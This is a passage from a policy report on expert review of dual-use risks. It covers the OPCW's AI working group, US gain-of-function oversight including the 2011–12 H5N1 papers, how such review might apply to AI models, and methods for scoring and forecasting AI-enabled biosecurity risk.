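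Judging by the OPCW summary, the members also had no test results from a developer to work from. Joana Iljazi of Google DeepMind explained how her company studies possible threats, tests models against set limits and then adds safeguards, but the summary of her talk gives no scores for any model. Members asked afterwards whether current evaluations were good enough to identify new threats.

The terms of reference had not asked for tests, and volunteers with one year and three meetings could hardly have run a large one. But the lack of tests weakens some of the group's conclusions. The group had solid grounds for saying that synthesis software and remote laboratories exist, that outsiders can use some of them, and that monitoring chemical purchases will miss part of the activity. It had weaker grounds for saying that the software and laboratories reduce the skill an attacker needs. It did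 not try to say by how much, or which AI models matter most, and it had no basis for doing so.

The members seem to have recognised the problem. They recommended that the OPCW develop its own ability to evaluate automated laboratories, including through "targeted exercises to explore real-world use cases".

### Sixteen recommendations, mostly about the OPCW itself

Only four of the recommendations are mainly about the risk of misuse, half as many as concern the OPCW's own use of AI.

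| Main subject | Number | What the group recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of misuse | 4 | Monitor automated laboratories; keep a list of synthesis-software vendors; work with AI developers, chemists and publishers; develop indicators of misuse |
| The OPCW's own use of AI | 8 | Process states' declarations; look for other uses in verification; improve chemical detection; hire AI specialists; train staff in virtual reality; simulate chemical plants; build a secure chatbot; map possible new threats |
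| Both | 4 | Keep monitoring AI; strengthen ties with other organisations; train member states; pair states that have advanced AI with states that are still developing it |

The recommendation to map possible threats could go in either of the first two rows, because the OPCW would use AI to look for dangerous chemicals and for routes that avoid the treaty's lists. Counting it under risk would make the split five to seven. Bartosz Grzybowski, a chemist who spoke in Shanghai, gave an example from illegal drugs that shows why such a search could be useful. An algorithm took 15 minutes to find every possible way to make one synthetic opioid. The routes involved about 350 chemicals, and the United States regulated only 13 of them.

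The group also had better evidence on the OPCW's internal work. About 90 member states declare their chemical activities, and nearly a third of these states use non-standard formats, including handwriting. Staff have to type in that information, which is slow and leads to errors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, had a similar problem and has built AI tools to help. Paul Schneeweiss of the IAEA explained these tools to the group in September.

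In this case, the OPCW group could cite a known problem, a comparable organisation and a system already in use. It proposed a pilot on a limited set of declarations, with close human checking, before any wider use. The recommendations about misuse include no similar pilot.

### Drafting the report with an AI model

The OPCW group used AI to help prepare its report on AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, helped members combine different people's contributions into draft text and track several documents over a period of months. An image generator made first versions of some illustrations, which people then redrew or restyled. The group disclosed this in an annex and wrote that human experts kept the final say.

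In the annex the group also claimed that people and AI together produced better work than either could have alone, but it offered no comparison to support this. The glossary, which members prepared with AI assistance to help ensure accuracy, contains at least one mistake. Its entry for "large language model" describes a program that uses "knowledge bases and inference rules" to imitate human experts. That is roughly the definition of an expert system, an older technology that works quite differently. It is unclear whether a person or the model introduced the error, but the human reviewers missed it.

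A wrong glossary entry does little harm to the recommendations. The model's role in merging the experts' contributions may matter more, because a summary can lose a qualification without anyone noticing. Readers might want to trace changes such as the disappearance of the September judgment about immediate risk. There is no evidence that the model caused that change, and the drafters may have had good reasons for it, but an annex identifying the passages the model drafted would have helped.

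### Experts who work for the companies concerned

People who build synthesis software know things about it that outsiders may take months to learn. Xia could tell the group where his company's kind of software fails, and Kuiper could explain how the main language models differ. A group of only treaty lawyers and academic chemists would probably have known less about both.

The difficulty is that several members had ties to products or companies that the group heard about:

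- Arthur Li worked for Chemical.AI, the company whose software Xia presented.
- Kuiper and Iljazi both worked for Google DeepMind.
- Molly Strausbaugh worked for CAS, which had launched synthesis-planning software in partnership with Jastrzębski's company.
- Mousannif had helped to develop a molecule-design platform that a colleague demonstrated in Shanghai.

Six of the fourteen invited speakers listed in the final report worked for companies. Members tried a respirator that came partly from Fondazione SAFE, an Italian non-profit whose representative spoke at the same meeting. The foundation's product then appeared in the report's table of training systems.

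None of this shows that anyone acted improperly. The recommendation to keep a list of vendors would bring more scrutiny to companies like Chemical.AI, which a self-interested member would not obviously want. But it also calls for special attention to tools that the public can use without verification, including open-source ones, and that might benefit an established vendor that checks its customers. The group's reliance on voluntary safeguards suits companies too, but it isn't evidence of influence, because the OPCW has no power over companies.

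The OPCW report lists every member's employer, so readers can spot these connections. It does not declare members' interests, such as shares, patents or consulting work. It also does not identify who drafted each recommendation, so readers cannot check whether Li helped write the one on vendors.

### What happens to the advice

The working group reports its findings to the board, which considers them before recommendations go to the Director-General. In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss, the board's secretary, and Mousannif, the group's vice-chair, describe the group's analysis as purely scientific and technical. They leave political considerations to the Director-General and the member states.

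Nearly all the recommendations call for action by the OPCW or its staff, whom the Director-General leads. Only the recommendation on pairing states requires member states to act themselves. This makes the advice easier to carry out, though doing so would still take money. In April, staff from the OPCW's inspection division told the group that tight budgets and confidentiality rules were already limiting their use of AI, drones and satellite images.

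The list of misuse indicators will only help if national authorities can act on it. Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's director of verification, told the same meeting that almost a third of member states did not yet have national laws to enforce their treaty obligations. An official in one of those states might recognise a suspicious order but have no legal power to investigate it. Browne also said that states disagreed about how to define risk when choosing sites to inspect, which could make it harder to give AI a larger role in that choice.

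Earlier advice has had some effect. After the board recommended in 2018 that the OPCW keep assessing AI, it held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry, though not until June 2022. A working group on education reported to the board in 2014. The OPCW carried out one of the group's recommendations by creating an advisory board on education and outreach.

These examples come from a report by the OPCW working group itself, which had no particular reason to list failures. The steps were also fairly easy, such as holding a workshop or setting up another committee. Hiring data scientists and building a secure system for declarations will cost more and take years, so they are a harder test of whether the board's advice changes what the organisation does.

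### A treaty without a science board

The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the OPCW and no standing science board. In 2024, 38 experts from 32 countries met in Trieste, Italy, for a trial to explore how a scientific body for the treaty might work, with AI as the test topic. The group was more than twice the size of the OPCW group, but it did not try to make recommendations.

The trial left out the step that took the OPCW group the most work, which was turning several experts' views into advice they could all accept. It could show whether a large and varied group can discuss the science productively, but not whether such a group would agree on what governments should do or whether governments would listen. By the end of 2024 the treaty's member states had not agreed to create a permanent body. Such a body would have no Director-General with inspectors and technical staff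 to carry out its advice, so most of its recommendations would have to go to the states themselves.

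## Boards that review single experiments

Because the Biological Weapons Convention has no science board, national governments do most of the assessment of risky biology. In the United States, reviewers consider one research project at a time and decide whether the government should pay for it, and on what conditions. The best-known advisory body in this system is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which first met in 2005. NSABB advises on the rules and, on rare occasions, on a particular study, but it cannot stop an experiment. Research institutions and funding agencies do the routine reviewing.

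### From recombinant DNA to biosecurity

In 1974 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US medical research, set up a committee to advise it on recombinant DNA, genetic material joined together from different sources. Researchers feared that the new technique might accidentally create a dangerous organism. NIH's 1976 safety guidelines banned some experiments. The national committee reviewed a few difficult ones, and local biosafety committees handled most of the rest. Those guidelines, much amended, are still in force. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes paperwork for low-risk research.

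The National Research Council's 2004 report added deliberate misuse to the list of concerns. It called for local review and a national board to guide the system. The government quickly created the board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), but didn't require institutions to review their own dual-use research until 2014.

NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* lists the board's yearly cost as about $147,000, plus a fifth of one employee's time. The health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members, who are supposed to meet about three times a year, but the board held no listed meetings between November 2012 and October 2014, or between May 2017 and January 2020.

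### How a review works

The current procedure comes from the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism a new or stronger ability. Much of this work is harmless. For example, adapting flu strains to grow well in eggs, a routine step in making vaccines, may count as gain of function, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. The policy targets a narrower class that it calls "dangerous gain-of-function research".

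| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| First screening | The lead researcher | Compares the project with the policy's definition and attests to the answer in writing |
| Initial analysis | The researcher and a committee at the institution | Weigh risks and benefits before applying, if the project might meet the definition |
| Second screening | The funding agency | Checks the researchers' answers, including those that reported no concern |
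| Full assessment | The researcher and the institution's committee | Write a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risk |
| Independent review | A single government-wide board | Recommends whether to fund the project, normally within 90 days |
| Decision | The funding agency | Funds the project with conditions, or declines |
| Follow-up | The institution's committee | Checks at least once a year that the researcher is keeping to the plan |

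A project fits the definition if it meets two criteria. It must aim at, achieve or run a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, helping it spread or weakening the protection that vaccines give. It must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. The government will not fund research that meets both criteria. If a project only has the potential to meet them, the independent board reviews it to make sure it will not do so. "Potential" here means experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but very unlikely.

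The board's main job is therefore to classify projects. In principle, a project in the prohibited category gets no funding, however useful it might be. But under a footnote to the definition, reviewers must weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm, so benefits can affect the classification. Two sensible reviewers could apply that footnote to the same proposal and classify it differently.

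The first screening is the weakest step, because the person who answers the question wants the grant. The U.S. Government tries to correct for this by letting the independent board audit up to 25 per cent of the negative answers each year. Even at that maximum rate, random audits would leave a false answer with a three in four chance of going unnoticed that year. But an institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years. A researcher who unexpectedly gets a dangerous result must stop work and report it within 24 hours.

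The policy requires each institution's review committee to have at least five members with relevant expertise and encourages institutions to include people from the local community. UNT Health, a Texas university, adopted its *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026) under the earlier rules. Under the charter, the committee is a subset of the university's biosafety committee that excludes its community members.

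### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

NSABB's reputation rests largely on one case. In 2011 two teams with NIH funding finished experiments on whether H5N1 bird flu could adapt to spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted his to *Nature*. Both used ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. The work raised fears of a deadly virus that could also spread easily between people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), H5N1 had an estimated fatality rate of about 60 per cent among known human cases but hardly ever passed from person to person.

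The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, asked the board what should happen to the two papers. By then it was too late to decide whether the experiments should be done, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta that September. In late 2011 the board unanimously advised the authors and journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments, the first time it had recommended withholding part of a paper.

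The advice had no legal force, but both journals waited. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to this kind of work, but the halt lasted about a year. In February the World Health Organization brought together experts, many of them flu specialists, and they favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Meanwhile, US officials looked for a workable way to give the missing details only to scientists and health authorities who needed them, but did not find one.

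The government then asked the board to reconsider. On 29 and 30 March 2012 its members read revised versions of the papers, heard from both researchers and received briefings in closed session. Fouchier explained that the ferrets that had caught the virus through the air had not died of it. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some further changes. It said it did so because the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse and the findings could help health authorities watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

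Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board who had voted against Fouchier's paper, wrote to NIH that the officials who chose the speakers and agenda had designed the March meeting to produce that result. NIH denied it. Members who changed their votes did have new text, new data and a clearer account of the benefits. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because part of the evidence was secret. Withholding the details was also a much less attractive option in March than in December because, without a way to share them selectively, it would have kept them from public health laboratories too.

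Critics of the research itself thought the board had become involved far too late. The Congressional Research Service quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the immunologist Barry Bloom, who warned in 2012 that releasing a modified virus could pose a "grave, and completely novel, threat to human health". Others objected to publishing the data at all. Defenders replied that flu viruses change constantly and that knowing which changes matter helps governments choose which vaccines to stockpile. A risk-benefit assessment might have settled the dispute, but some researchers doubt that it can do so reliably, because no single repository collects laboratory accidents and people differ in how much risk they will accept. Others answer that many fields assess risk with incomplete data.

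Review before publication worked badly in this case. The US biosecurity board could delay the papers, but it could not make the experiments safer or undo what the researchers knew. It also had no legal power to stop publication, whereas the Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad. The government granted the licence in April 2012.

### The rules since 2012

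The US government moved the review to an earlier stage of research. On 29 March 2012, the first day of that second meeting, it issued a policy requiring funding agencies to look for dual-use work on 15 listed agents and toxins. A companion policy in 2014 required research institutions to do the same.

In October 2014 the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function work on influenza and the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS while the government reconsidered its rules. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 18 affected projects and contracts, 7 of which later received exemptions. During the pause, a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, analysed the risks and benefits, and NSABB (2016) set out how its recommendations would feed into a White House policy. This work led to White House guidance in January 2017 and an HHS framework that December. Under the framework, HHS reviewed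 research expected to create or use enhanced pandemic pathogens before funding it. HHS was the only agency to set up such a process.

A review board can do little about a project that nobody refers to it, so much depended on which projects agencies sent for review. Referral was the issue in the dispute over a study of bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH, which had funded the study, reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework applied to it. Critics said both should have applied. The study's defenders argued that the altered virus was no better at spreading, since the original could already infect human cells.

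HHS reconvened NSABB in 2022 to examine these rules, and the board proposed a broader framework in March 2023. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, told a Senate committee that the existing US system was imperfect but "arguably" the most rigorous in the world. A Senate bill, the *Risky Research Review Act*, would go further by creating an independent agency to review federal funding for such research, with a board that includes nine presidential appointees. According to the Congressional Research Service, that board's votes would bind the agencies, whereas the board in the 2026 policy only makes recommendations.

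In May 2024 the White House combined the earlier policies into one, with two categories of research. Universities spent a year preparing for it. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which blocked it and told agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research. The order also required a replacement within 120 days, but the replacement took more than a year.

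Earlier rules mostly required extra scrutiny, but the 2026 policy forbids federal funding for any research that meets its definition. It also drops the list of agents, so researchers must consider any organism that might qualify. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

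Many scientists disliked the wording, including some who want tighter control. Lipsitch thought agencies might apply it too loosely or too strictly, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, expected it to discourage research on infectious disease in general. The government's suspension of 40 projects in 2025 partly supports her view. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some were antibody studies. Allen Segal of the microbiologists' society ASM told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than prohibit the work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

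The government is still setting up the new system. It gave itself until 18 October 2026 to create the independent board and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to form their committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until both the guidance and the review process are in place.

NSABB has no role in the new policy. Its charter was due to lapse in April 2026 unless the health secretary renewed it, and NIH shows no renewal. NIH lists five voting members and no meeting since November 2024. Federal law still requires the board to exist.

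### What carries over to AI

Experts who review an AI model, like those who review an experiment, try to judge before any harm occurs what the work might let other people do. The practical conditions of the two kinds of review are quite different.

| | Biological experiment | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers judge | One project with a stated aim and named staff | A system that many people may use for many purposes |
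| Earliest useful moment | Before funding, while the researcher can change the design | Before training, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do |
| Last useful moment | Before publication | Before release of the weights; later, if the developer keeps the model on its own servers |
| Number of cases | 18 projects in the 2014 pause, 40 in the 2025 suspensions | Every new model and major update |
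| Government's leverage | Strong, because the researcher needs a grant | Strong over publicly funded models, weak over private developers |

The unit of review matters most, because a model that passes review can go on to help with thousands of experiments that the reviewers never saw. An approved experiment stays roughly the same, and the researcher must report any change. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had disrupted five cases in which people might have been using its models to support biological weapons work. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses, and Anthropic found it difficult to tell what they intended. A review board would have had a proposal, a list of staff and an institution to question, while Anthropic had the users' queries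 and whatever they chose to reveal about themselves.

Developers could use both kinds of evidence. A developer that restricts help with biological questions might offer more to users who show proof of an approved research plan. This would give honest scientists a way through the restrictions, though it would not stop a determined liar.

Once *Science* printed a bird flu method, anyone could read it, and publishing an AI model's weights is just as final. But a developer can instead keep the model on its own servers, admit some users and later cut them off, an option the bird flu board lacked. Review before release therefore makes more sense for models than review before publication did for the flu papers, although it still comes after the developer has built the model and its staff can use it. Review before training would come early enough to change the data, but the reviewers would have to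 predict the model's abilities. Early test results could serve as a warning during training, while developers can still change course.

Speed is another difficulty. A ninety-day review is tolerable for a study that will run for years, but if a developer updates a model several times in that period, the verdict might apply to a version that few people still use. Reviewers could examine only the biggest changes, but the developer would probably make the first judgment about which changes qualify, as researchers now do for their experiments.

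### Who would have to submit a model

Grants give the government influence over biology research that it mostly lacks over AI. Most of the money for the largest AI models is private, so a condition on research grants would not cover them. Even in biology, that influence is limited. The Congressional Research Service cites a Gryphon Scientific estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

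Board review would reach many of the specialised biological models that university scientists build, but the US government has chosen not to use it for them. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even when the aim is to design a new biological agent, unless a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern is involved. If a researcher then proposes to make the agent, the policy applies to that proposal. The White House's science office will convene an interagency group to monitor AI in biology, an approach that Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts with an outright ban.

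There is a reasonable case for exempting computational work. A design on a computer can't infect anyone, most designs probably fail in the laboratory, and reviewing every piece of biological software would overwhelm the committees. But the exemption leaves a gap when one group does the computational work and another does the laboratory work. Suppose a university team trains a model to design viral genomes and puts it online, and a private company with no federal funding uses it to make a virus. The policy exempts the team from the prohibition because its work is computational, and only encourages the company to adopt similar oversight. Both could avoid the review that would be mandatory if a single federally funded laboratory proposed to make the virus.

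Proposals to close this gap go back to 2024. NSABB was charged that year with working out how to assess AI models and biological datasets that might help someone design a dangerous pathogen, including how to test the models and restrict access to them. NIH lists no report from that work. That October, CAISI's predecessor asked for public comment on similar questions in *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (Federal Register, 2024). The request listed relevant systems ranging from protein-design tools to automated laboratories. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has since published a paper on "upstream" risk-benefit reviews of dual-use AI and biology.

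Other researchers propose sorting data about pathogens into five levels, according to how much it might add to a model's dangerous abilities, with tighter technical controls at each higher level. The most sensitive data would link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. This would bring back something like the old list of agents, but for datasets instead of organisms. Reviewers could apply it before anyone trains a model.

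Controls on new datasets could slow vaccine research and outbreak tracking, which depend on open data, and they cannot recall copies of old datasets. Reviewers would also have to guess which data will matter to models that nobody has built. Scoring systems can make such guesses more consistent, as a National Academies framework for synthetic biology tries to do, but the guesses can still be wrong.

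Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins centre, wants the government to review the country's most powerful models for severe national security risks. Bettelheim and Owens also report that researchers at several universities complain that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments, an omission that other parts of the life sciences would not tolerate. The researchers' comparison is fair, but biology's standards rest partly on decades of grant conditions. NIH's safety guidelines, for instance, cover a whole institution once it takes NIH money, including projects funded by others. The government could put the same condition on universities that train biological models. It would probably need a new law to require a review from a private AI company that wants no grant.

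## Scoring and forecasting risk by expert judgement

A government office that monitors many technologies has to decide which deserve attention first. The evidence comes in forms that are hard to compare, such as laboratory papers, test scores, accident records and experts' own experience in the lab. Experts combine this evidence mainly by rating each technology against a list of criteria or by estimating the probability of a specified disaster.

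### Tucker's two ratings

Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, edited a 2012 book that rated 14 emerging technologies. He had published an earlier version of the scheme in *Double-Edged Innovations* (Tucker, 2010), a report for the US Defense Department. The report rated each technology separately for its risk of misuse and its "governability", meaning how well laws, guidelines or professional norms could control it.

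| Rating | Criterion | What makes the rating higher |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of misuse | Ease of misuse | Users need little expertise or hands-on skill |
| Risk of misuse | Accessibility | The technology is on sale at an affordable price |
| Risk of misuse | Magnitude of harm | Misuse could cause many deaths, high costs or wide disruption |
| Risk of misuse | Imminence | Someone could misuse the technology in its present state |
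| Governability | Embodiment | It consists of hardware more than information |
| Governability | Maturity | It is between late development and early sales |
| Governability | Convergence | It draws on few scientific disciplines |
| Governability | Rate of advance | It improves slowly |
| Governability | International diffusion | Few countries have it |

The raters marked each criterion high, medium or low and averaged the marks. Miniature chemical reactors scored medium for ease of misuse and high for the other three risk criteria, so their overall risk was high. Gene therapy scored medium for accessibility and low for everything else, so its overall risk was low. Technologies that scored at least medium on both risk and governability became priorities for new controls.

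The averaging does not quite fit Tucker's own definitions. He defined a high overall risk as one that is both imminent and potentially large in scale. A technology could meet that definition and still average out to medium if it scored low on ease and accessibility.

The ratings also changed between the two versions. In 2010 two technologies scored high on both risk and governability: the miniature reactors and the synthesis of viral genomes. By 2012 only the reactors did, according to *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, Michael Moodie's review of the book for the Arms Control Association. Psychoactive drug development was rated too hard to govern to be a priority in 2010 but was on the priority list in 2012. The ratings alone do not show whether the technologies or the raters had changed.

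Moodie asked whether another group with equal expertise would have reached the same conclusions. He also objected to the book's assumption that someone will want to misuse each technology. Tucker made this assumption because motives are hard to assess, but it leaves much of what determines risk out of his "risk of misuse."

Some of the criteria are hard to apply. *Innovation, Dual use, and Security* (Sprinkle, 2013), another review of the book, mentions that one of the book's contributors had trouble with "embodiment" because DNA is both a physical material and a carrier of information. An AI model would pose a similar problem, since its weights are a file but running a large model takes a lot of hardware.

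### The National Academies' ranking of synthetic biology

The Defense Department later asked the US National Academies for a way to assess synthetic biology, which modifies organisms or builds new ones. A committee of 13 experts answered in the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018). Its framework has four factors:

- **Usability of the technology:** how easy it is to use, how fast it is developing, what obstacles remain and how well it combines with other technologies.
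- **Usability as a weapon:** how hard production and delivery would be, how many people it could harm and how predictable the result is.
- **Requirements of actors:** the expertise, resources and size of organisation that an attacker would need.
- **Potential for mitigation:** how well the defenders could prevent an attack, recognise it, trace it and deal with the consequences.

The committee compared 12 capabilities, such as re-creating a known virus. For each factor, members put one capability near the middle of a scale and then discussed where the next belonged relative to it. They drew wide bars for uncertain ratings. The bar for re-creating known pathogens was so wide that they split the entry into viruses and bacteria. In the final ranking, viruses were in the top group and bacteria were near the bottom.

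The committee used no numerical scores or weights, partly because the factors overlap. A method that needs little equipment, for example, is easier for an attacker to use and harder for the police to notice. Members found it easier to agree without numbers. But they made the final ranking by overall judgement, so nobody can recalculate it from the ratings for each factor.

The National Academies, for instance, rated re-creating known viruses high for the usability of the technology but only medium-high, medium and medium-low on the other factors. They still put it in the top group, citing usability. They put another capability there because its novelty would make a response difficult. In effect, the committee weighted the factors differently for different capabilities, which may well be sensible, but an outsider can't check the weighting.

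The ranking also leaves out attackers' intentions and actual abilities, which would probably have required classified information to assess, and the committee did not gather much data on US defences. The committee therefore described its results as levels of concern.

### How one weight or one vote can change the order

Suppose three experts use the four factors to compare two AI tools. The first is an assistant that helps people plan laboratory work. Anyone can use it in a browser, but it mostly explains ordinary steps, and the developer can cut off suspicious users. The second is a specialised design program that takes skill to run but could suggest more harmful products. Each expert rates both tools on each factor from 1 (low concern) to 5 (high concern), and the panel uses the median rating.

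| | Planning assistant | Design program |
|---|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | 5 | 2 |
| Usability as a weapon | 2 | 5 |
| Requirements of actors | 4 | 2 |
| Potential for mitigation | 2 | 3 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **3.25** | **3.00** |
| Average if "usability as a weapon" counts double | 3.00 | 3.40 |
| Average if one expert changes one rating | 2.75 | 3.00 |

With equal weights, the planning assistant is the greater concern. If the panel doubles the weight on usability as a weapon, the design program ranks higher, even though neither tool has changed.

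The last row shows the effect of changing one rating. The experts had rated the assistant 2, 4 and 4 on the requirements of actors, so the middle rating was 4. If one of them decides that a novice could not carry out the assistant's plans and lowers a 4 to a 2, the middle rating falls to 2 and the order reverses again.

An average also lets a high score on one factor make up for a low score on another. A tool that scores 5, 1, 5 and 5 averages 4, although the 1 may mean it is nearly useless as a weapon. Multiplying the scores would treat the factors more like steps that must all succeed, but the result would be more sensitive to each low rating. A panel that publishes only its final ranking hides these choices, so it should also show how the ranking changes under other reasonable weights.

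### Delphi rounds

The OPCW's working group discussed its findings until it reached a consensus. In such open discussions, a senior or confident member can sway the others. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to reduce this influence.

In a Delphi study, experts first answer the questions privately and give their reasons. An organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and arguments, and the experts answer again. This repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much. If four experts put a probability near 1 per cent and a fifth says 20 per cent, the fifth has to explain why. The explanation may include a fact the others did not know, and they can accept it without knowing who supplied it.

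Experts' answers usually move closer together over the rounds of a Delphi study. This is a good sign if they are responding to better arguments, but some may just be moving towards the majority. The organiser can't easily tell which has happened from the numbers, so the report should keep the reasons that dissenters gave.

### Cooke's method

Delphi normally gives every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions to which only the organiser knows the answers. For each question, an expert gives a best guess and a range that they think has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true answer.

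Cooke's method scores each expert on calibration and information. Calibration measures how well the expert's ranges match reality, and the score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Information measures how narrow the ranges are, because a range of "between 0 and 100 per cent" is useless even though it always contains the right answer. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and the organiser can exclude anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off.

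In the invented example below, three experts have answered 20 test questions. If an expert's 90 per cent ranges are good, about two of the true answers should fall outside them. The calibration scores are calculated assuming that, for each expert, as many true answers fall above the ranges as below them, and that those inside the ranges fall equally on either side of the best guess.

| Expert | Answers outside the range | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of the weight | Estimate on the real question |
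|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 20 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 61% | 2% |
| B | 2 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 39% | 6% |
| C | 10 of 20 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0.0003 | Under 0.1% | 30% |

The simple average of the three estimates is 12.7 per cent, but the weighted average is 3.6 per cent. Expert C gave the narrowest ranges but was wrong half the time, so C's estimate gets almost no weight. Expert A gets more weight than Expert B, who was better calibrated, because A's ranges were much narrower and still fairly reliable.

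The method depends on test questions that resemble the real one. An organiser can ask about past outbreaks or laboratory success rates, but no known answers exist for questions about epidemics caused with AI's help. C might also be the only person on the panel who understands a new danger, and the method would then discard the most useful opinion.

### The 2025 study of AI in biology

In 2025 the National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a study of AI and biosecurity that the October 2023 executive order on AI had called for. It was a joint project of the Academies' boards for life sciences and computing and their committee on international security and arms control. The Defense Department helped to pay for it.

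The National Academies committee's brief covered AI-enabled biological design tools and their training data, so general-purpose chatbots were not the main subject. Its main concern was threats that could spread from person to person and cause an epidemic or pandemic. Members reviewed the evidence and reached agreed conclusions, as Academies committees normally do. They assessed what AI tools could do at different levels of biological complexity rather than producing another overall ranking.

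The committee found that the tools could already help design single molecules such as proteins. They were much weaker at predicting how a pathogen causes disease, as the summary chart in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* shows, and they could not design a new virus from scratch. One reason was a lack of data. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a blog post about the report, explains that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. The committee therefore treated new data as an early sign of new capabilities.

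*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) contrasts an "if-then" approach with blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. Under this approach, if researchers collect a certain kind of dataset, officials should watch for the capability it could make possible. If that capability appears, they should look for its results.

The committee's view of whole-genome design was soon out of date. In September 2025, six months after the assessment was published, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses are very small and cannot infect people, and the researchers used a well-studied natural virus as a template. The result did not show that AI can predict how a virus will cause disease in humans.

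### Forecasting a human-caused epidemic

Neither of the Academies' studies estimated how likely a disaster is. The Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit, asked for such estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. More than half of the experts had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the institute describes the survey as the largest of its kind.

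The participants estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the estimate under various assumptions about what AI could do.

| Assumption | Median expert estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
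| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in the third row, but they are demanding. Developers would have to keep the leading models closed and protect them against users who try to get around their restrictions, and companies that make DNA to order would have to check their customers and orders. The safeguards on models would fail if one developer released the weights of a sufficiently capable model.

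Most participants expected AI to match the top team of virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the comparison with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The institute thought AI had probably also reached a second capability on its list.

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the median estimate should then have risen to about 1.5 per cent, but a later survey by the same institute suggests that it didn't. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question after o3 had passed the test, and their median was again 0.3 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the two groups were different and the second survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Perhaps people find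 a milestone more alarming before AI reaches it, and afterwards notice what the test left out.

### Checking the forecasters

The second survey also asked forecasters for a prediction that could be checked against the results of a trial. In the trial, novices attempted three laboratory tasks, some using only the internet and others also using language models.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
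|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

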